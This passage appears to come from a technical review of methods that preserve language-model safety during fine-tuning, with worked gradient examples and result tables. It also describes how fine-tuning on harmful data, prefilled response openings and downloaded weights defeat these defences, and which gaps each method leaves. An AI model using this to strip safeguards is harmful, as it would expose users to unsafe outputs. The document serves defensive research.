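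g′ = (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The new step is (−0.32, 0.24). Its dot product with s is zero, so the loss on refusals does not change to first order. The fine-tuning loss falls by about 1.6 instead of 2.0.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that gradients on safety data lie in a low-rank subspace, that gradients on useful tasks spread over many more directions, and that the two often conflict. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the parts of the fine-tuning gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. They proved that the fine-tuning loss still converges and that the drop in safety is bounded. In their experiments, SPF maintained task performance and recovered nearly all of the original safety, even with adversarial training data.

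Removing only conflicts changes the update less than removing all movement along s. If g were (4, 2), an ordinary step would lower both losses, so a rule that removes only conflicts would not change it.

SPF estimates the main safety direction from a single example. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the gradient from one refusal overlaps with the gradient from a batch, but this is only weak support for relying on one example. Quite different requests might need directions that one example does not reveal.

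*SPARD* (2026) takes the ordinary step first, then moves the weights back into a region where a linear estimate of the safety loss is below a threshold. The developer can set the threshold to the original model's average loss on safety data. If the model in the example starts exactly at the threshold, the ordinary step raises the estimated loss 0.2 above it. Moving back by 0.2 along s turns (−0.2, 0.4) into (−0.32, 0.24), the same step as before. Over a long run, the two rules differ because a threshold lets the method repair damage built up from small errors, whereas removing conflicts only prevents new damage.

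Both rules rely on the slope of the safety loss, which can be zero where protection should begin. In the earlier example of a bending path, the fine-tuning loss was −u + 0.1uv and the safety loss was 50v². Training started at (0, 0), where the safety loss has no slope, so there is no conflict to remove. Once v falls below zero, lowering it further raises the safety loss, which creates a conflict. With a learning rate of 0.01, removing conflicts would stop v at −0.00001, provided the method recomputes the safety gradient at every step.

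### Fixed projections inside LoRA

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, compute a projection once and build it into the adapter. They run about 300 harmful prompts, with safe responses, through the original model and record the outputs of each weight matrix. The columns of U are the 32 leading directions of those outputs. For an input x, the adapter then adds

(I − UUᵀ)BAx

to the matrix's output, so it cannot add anything along those 32 directions. This assumes that the outputs that matter for refusal occupy a small subspace, much like the one Wei and colleagues deleted to remove refusals.

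The researchers fine-tuned four models on Alpaca for one pass through the data and tested them on harmful requests they had not used to compute U. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses with rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 31.7 |

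Usefulness was measured by training Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions. At rank 16, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% over eight tests, compared with 59.2% for LoRA. More than half of this advantage came from HellaSwag, where LoRA scored only 32.6% and random guessing would score about 25%. At rank 32, LoRA was slightly ahead on the other seven tests.

The projection makes learning the new task harder, so SaLoRA compensates by starting A and B from directions relevant to that task. With LoRA's ordinary starting values, SaLoRA learned the task less well than LoRA.

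SaLoRA also leaves much of a layer's output on harmful prompts unprotected. For example, if the layer outputs (5, 0) when the model refuses and U contains only (1, 0), the adapter can still change that output to (5, 9), which may change how later layers respond.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardSpace, which closes this gap by projecting the adapter's input instead of its output. The method records the input vectors that reach a weight matrix when the model processes harmful prompts, and stores them as the columns of a matrix X. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero span its null space, the set of directions in which these inputs have no component. GuardSpace applies a projection P onto this null space before the adapter, so the adapter's contribution for an input x is BAPx. For any recorded harmful input, Px is zero, so the adapter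 adds nothing, however large A and B become.

This guarantee extends through the whole network. If the first layer's outputs on a recorded prompt stay the same, so do the second layer's inputs, and so on through the last layer. The model therefore gives the same probabilities for the first token of its response as before fine-tuning. The guarantee doesn't cover later tokens if X contains only prompts, but a response that opens with a refusal usually remains one. It also doesn't cover a harmful opening supplied by an attacker.

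The guarantee is probably only approximate. The attention matrices of Llama-2-7B take inputs of 4,096 numbers, and GuardSpace uses 520 harmful prompts. Even at eight tokens per prompt, these would produce more than 4,096 vectors, which would normally span the whole input space and leave no exact null space. The software would then have to treat small eigenvalues as zero. The prompts must also resemble the requests the model will later receive. After fine-tuning, 24.8% of responses to new harmful requests were unsafe with 120 prompts, compared with 4.4% with 220.

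GuardSpace also initializes the adapters from the parts of W that contribute least to W's outputs on harmful prompts. The researchers trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to new malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe.

| Model and task | Harmful score, before | Harmful score, LoRA | Harmful score, GuardSpace | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
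|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 4.4 | 48.0 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 4.4 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 4.4 | 56.0 | 3.6 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 4.8 | 30.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 2.0 | 50.0 | 2.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 10.4 | 60.0 | 12.4 | 40.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 9.6 | 74.0 | 12.0 | 66.4 | 73.8 |

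The projector provides nearly all of the safety. The harmful score for Llama-2-7B on mathematics was 52.0 without the projector and 5.2 without the special starting values. The accuracy comparison is less fair because GuardSpace trained adapters of rank 128, while the 2025 version of *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* gives a rank of 8 for ordinary LoRA. The extra capacity may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

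### Correcting a finished adapter

A developer who already has a fine-tuned adapter can try to remove its harmful part. Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) projects the adapter's update onto a subspace derived from the difference between the aligned and unaligned models' weights, but only in the layers where the update deviates most from that subspace. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this all-or-nothing projection with gradual shrinking.

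They find the leading input and output directions of the safety weight difference, keeping enough to cover 95% of its squared size. These directions divide the adapter's update into four blocks. One lies inside both the input and the output subspace, two lie inside only one of them, and the last lies outside both. CSULoRA leaves the block inside both subspaces unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

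γ = 1 / (1 + E / (E₀ + 0.05T))

where E is that block's squared size, E₀ is the squared size of the unchanged block, and T is the total. This is the exact solution to the problem of staying close to the original update while paying a penalty for movement outside the subspaces. A final singular value decomposition reduces the result to the adapter's original rank.

For example, suppose the unchanged block has a squared size of 5 and the other three have squared sizes of 5, 10 and 80. The denominator E₀ + 0.05T is 10, so the three factors are 2/3, 1/2 and 1/9. The largest block's squared size falls from 80 to about 1, which makes it the smallest of the four, and the whole update becomes about a third as long.

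The researchers fine-tuned two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. They compared CSULoRA with several other methods, including AlignGuard-LoRA, which uses a Fisher matrix to limit drift in safety-related directions. The table shows the attack success rate on 520 requests and the average score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, as percentages.

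| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Gemma-3-4B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.5 | 81.8 | 49.2 | 84.4 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA kept 60% of the improvement in instruction following on Llama and all of it on Gemma. The researchers counted refusals by checking answers against a list of phrases, so they did not measure how harmful the remaining answers were.

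AlignGuard-LoRA is the method closest to the Fisher-matrix theory of Springer and colleagues, but it did no better than LoRA in one test with recommended settings. This suggests that a sensible measure of curvature does not guarantee a working defence.

It is also unclear how much of CSULoRA's benefit comes from the safety subspaces. When most of an update lies outside them, the formula shrinks the whole update severely, and a much smaller update would do less harm regardless of which subspaces were used. The same doubt applies to AsFT. Shrinking every adapter matrix uniformly until the IFEval score falls to CSULoRA's level would settle the question, but the comparison does not include this test.

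### Using the curvature of the new task

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* makes harmful answers less likely again while trying not to disturb the new skill. It needs a set of useful examples to retain and a set of harmful ones to forget. Let H be the Hessian of the loss on the useful examples and f the gradient of the loss on the harmful ones. The correction is

change in weights = H⁻¹f

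This moves the weights furthest in directions where the useful loss is flat. Suppose H has eigenvalues of 20 and 1 and f is (1, 1). The correction is (0.05, 1), which raises the harmful loss by about 1.05 and the useful loss by 0.525. Raising the harmful loss by the same amount along f would take a step of (0.525, 0.525), which would raise the useful loss by 2.9. The method thus deliberately uses the flat directions through which fine-tuning may have weakened safety.

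The method works only with LoRA's weights and approximates H⁻¹ from a short history of gradients. It also limits the step size and is designed to keep the rise in useful loss below 0.1.

Their case for the method rests partly on a comparison of loss landscapes before and after fine-tuning. For Llama-3 8B, they report a structural difference of 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. To get these figures, they chose two directions in weight space using gradients and moved the weights along them to 400 points on a grid. They calculated the loss at each point from 32 examples, then the curvature of the resulting surface. The structural difference is

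(1 − |correlation between the two curvature maps|) × 100%

so the correlations were about 0.985 and 0.796.

The measure cannot support the researchers' conclusion that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. It uses the absolute value of a correlation, which ignores scale and sign, so the difference would be 0% even if fine-tuning made the surface ten times as steep everywhere or turned every valley into a hill. The grid also covers only two directions out of billions. The losses of individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995, but this would not change if every harmful answer became more likely by the same factor. Both figures are compatible with the model refusing far fewer harmful requests.

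The method itself worked well after harmless fine-tuning on Dolly. The table gives harmful response rates in percent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SaLoRA | Curvature-aware restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The loss on Dolly was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than with LoRA. Fine-tuning had cut Qwen's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76.4% to 60.2%, and the correction brought it back to 75.1%. The correction may therefore work partly by undoing the fine-tuning. The correction gave less protection when an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a response. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was then 63.0%, compared with 78.4% for LoRA and 47.4% for the original model.

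### When a fixed subspace goes out of date

A projection computed at the start of training protects the directions that are sensitive at that point. Springer and colleagues argue that these directions can change as the weights move. In the earlier two-weight example with a safety cost of 50(v + 0.05u²)², unprotected fine-tuning raised the cost to only 0.0002. A projection fixed at (0, 0), where the cost is sensitive only to v, would hold v at zero, and the cost would reach 2 when u reached 2. The example is contrived, but it shows that protecting an outdated direction can reduce safety more than fine-tuning without protection.

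GuardSpace's projector depends on the layer inputs that its recorded harmful prompts produce, and it keeps those inputs from changing. For these prompts, the guarantee holds for weight changes of any size, unlike one based on slope or curvature at a single point. Over eight passes through the training data, the attack success rate stayed near its lowest level with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it. SaLoRA does not keep the layer inputs fixed, because its adapters can change a layer's outputs on harmful prompts and therefore the inputs to later layers.

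In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues extract a low-rank safety subspace and report that it stays stable during fine-tuning. A convincing test of this stability would correct for how far the weights moved, as Liao and Kyrillidis did for the Hessian, and check that the subspace still controls refusals after fine-tuning.

Recomputing the subspace avoids the problem but takes extra computation. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this for the reverse task, protecting general abilities while a model learns safety. Every K steps, it computes new gradients on M small sets of general examples and removes their directions from each safety step. With M = 3 and K = 50, it would need three extra gradient calculations for every 50 steps. Thomas's measurements suggest another drawback, since directions estimated from small batches can differ greatly even when the weights have not moved.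 A method that recomputes its subspace often should therefore use enough data to distinguish real change from sampling noise.

### When safety and useful learning share directions

Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace that contained the harmful part of an update but little of the useful part. If safety and usefulness share directions, blocking some of those directions should also block learning. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues accept that their safety subspace is only a proxy and may include directions that serve other purposes. Li, Si and colleagues assume some sharing in their explanation of why harmless data damages safety. They prove that harmless prompts which activate safety-related weights also produce gradients that disturb those weights.

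GuardSpace measures most directly how much accuracy is lost by protecting safety. In four comparisons with the same starting values, adding the projector lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 6.1 points for Llama-2-7B and by 1.8 and 1.9 points for Mistral-7B, while the harmful score fell by at least 46 points each time. The lost accuracy indicates that safety and the tasks share some directions, but the models still learned the tasks.

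This does not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues. They tried to separate useful and harmful changes that were mixed together in updates training had already produced. GuardSpace restricts the directions available to training from the start, so any solution must lie within those that remain. There may be many such solutions, since Aghajanyan and colleagues could fine-tune models within small random subspaces.

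In the freezing experiment of Wei and colleagues, the unfrozen weights could still change the response to a harmful prompt. GuardSpace instead lets every adapter change, but removes each adapter's effect on the recorded harmful inputs. Tasks whose inputs closely resemble harmful requests, such as answering medical or security questions, would be a harder test than film reviews and arithmetic, because the model would have to learn from inputs that the projector largely removes.

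### Harmless data, harmful data and stolen control

The methods have faced quite different tests.

| Method | Fine-tuning data in the safety tests | Model size, billions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| LoX | Harmless and harmful | 7 |
| SaLoRA | Harmless only | 7 to 13 |
| GuardSpace | 0% to 20% harmful | 7 to 9 |
| CSULoRA | 5% harmful | 3 and 4 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | Harmless only | 7 and 8 |

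Methods that protect safety when the fine-tuning data is harmless do not reliably do so when it includes unsafe examples. SaLoRA did well in its own tests and in the Dolly experiment, both with harmless data. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues included 5% unsafe examples, the attack success rate on Llama was 40.6% with SaLoRA and 60.6% with LoRA, but on Gemma SaLoRA did worse than LoRA, at 54.6% compared with 48.9%. The unsafe examples may not be the only reason for SaLoRA's weaker results, since they also computed the projection from only 64 safety examples and trained for three passes instead of one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce SaLoRA in their setting and found it consistently worse than every other method they reported.

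*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that existing defences weaken sharply as the share of harmful data grows, which it attributes to conflicts between the gradients of the user's task and of safety. In the GuardSpace experiments with Llama-2-7B on mathematics, AsFT's harmful score rose from 2.4 with clean data to 20.8 with 20% harmful data, while GuardSpace's stayed between 1.2 and 3.6.

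Even 20% harmful data is a limited attack. It represents a customer who uploads bad examples to a fine-tuning service. The developer still runs the training and can insert a projector or correct the adapter afterwards. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the protection out, as Lermen and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 illustrates. Only a method that changes the weights before release, such as LoX, could slow that attacker. If the developer has also published the base model, the attacker can start from that instead, which has no safety training to remove.
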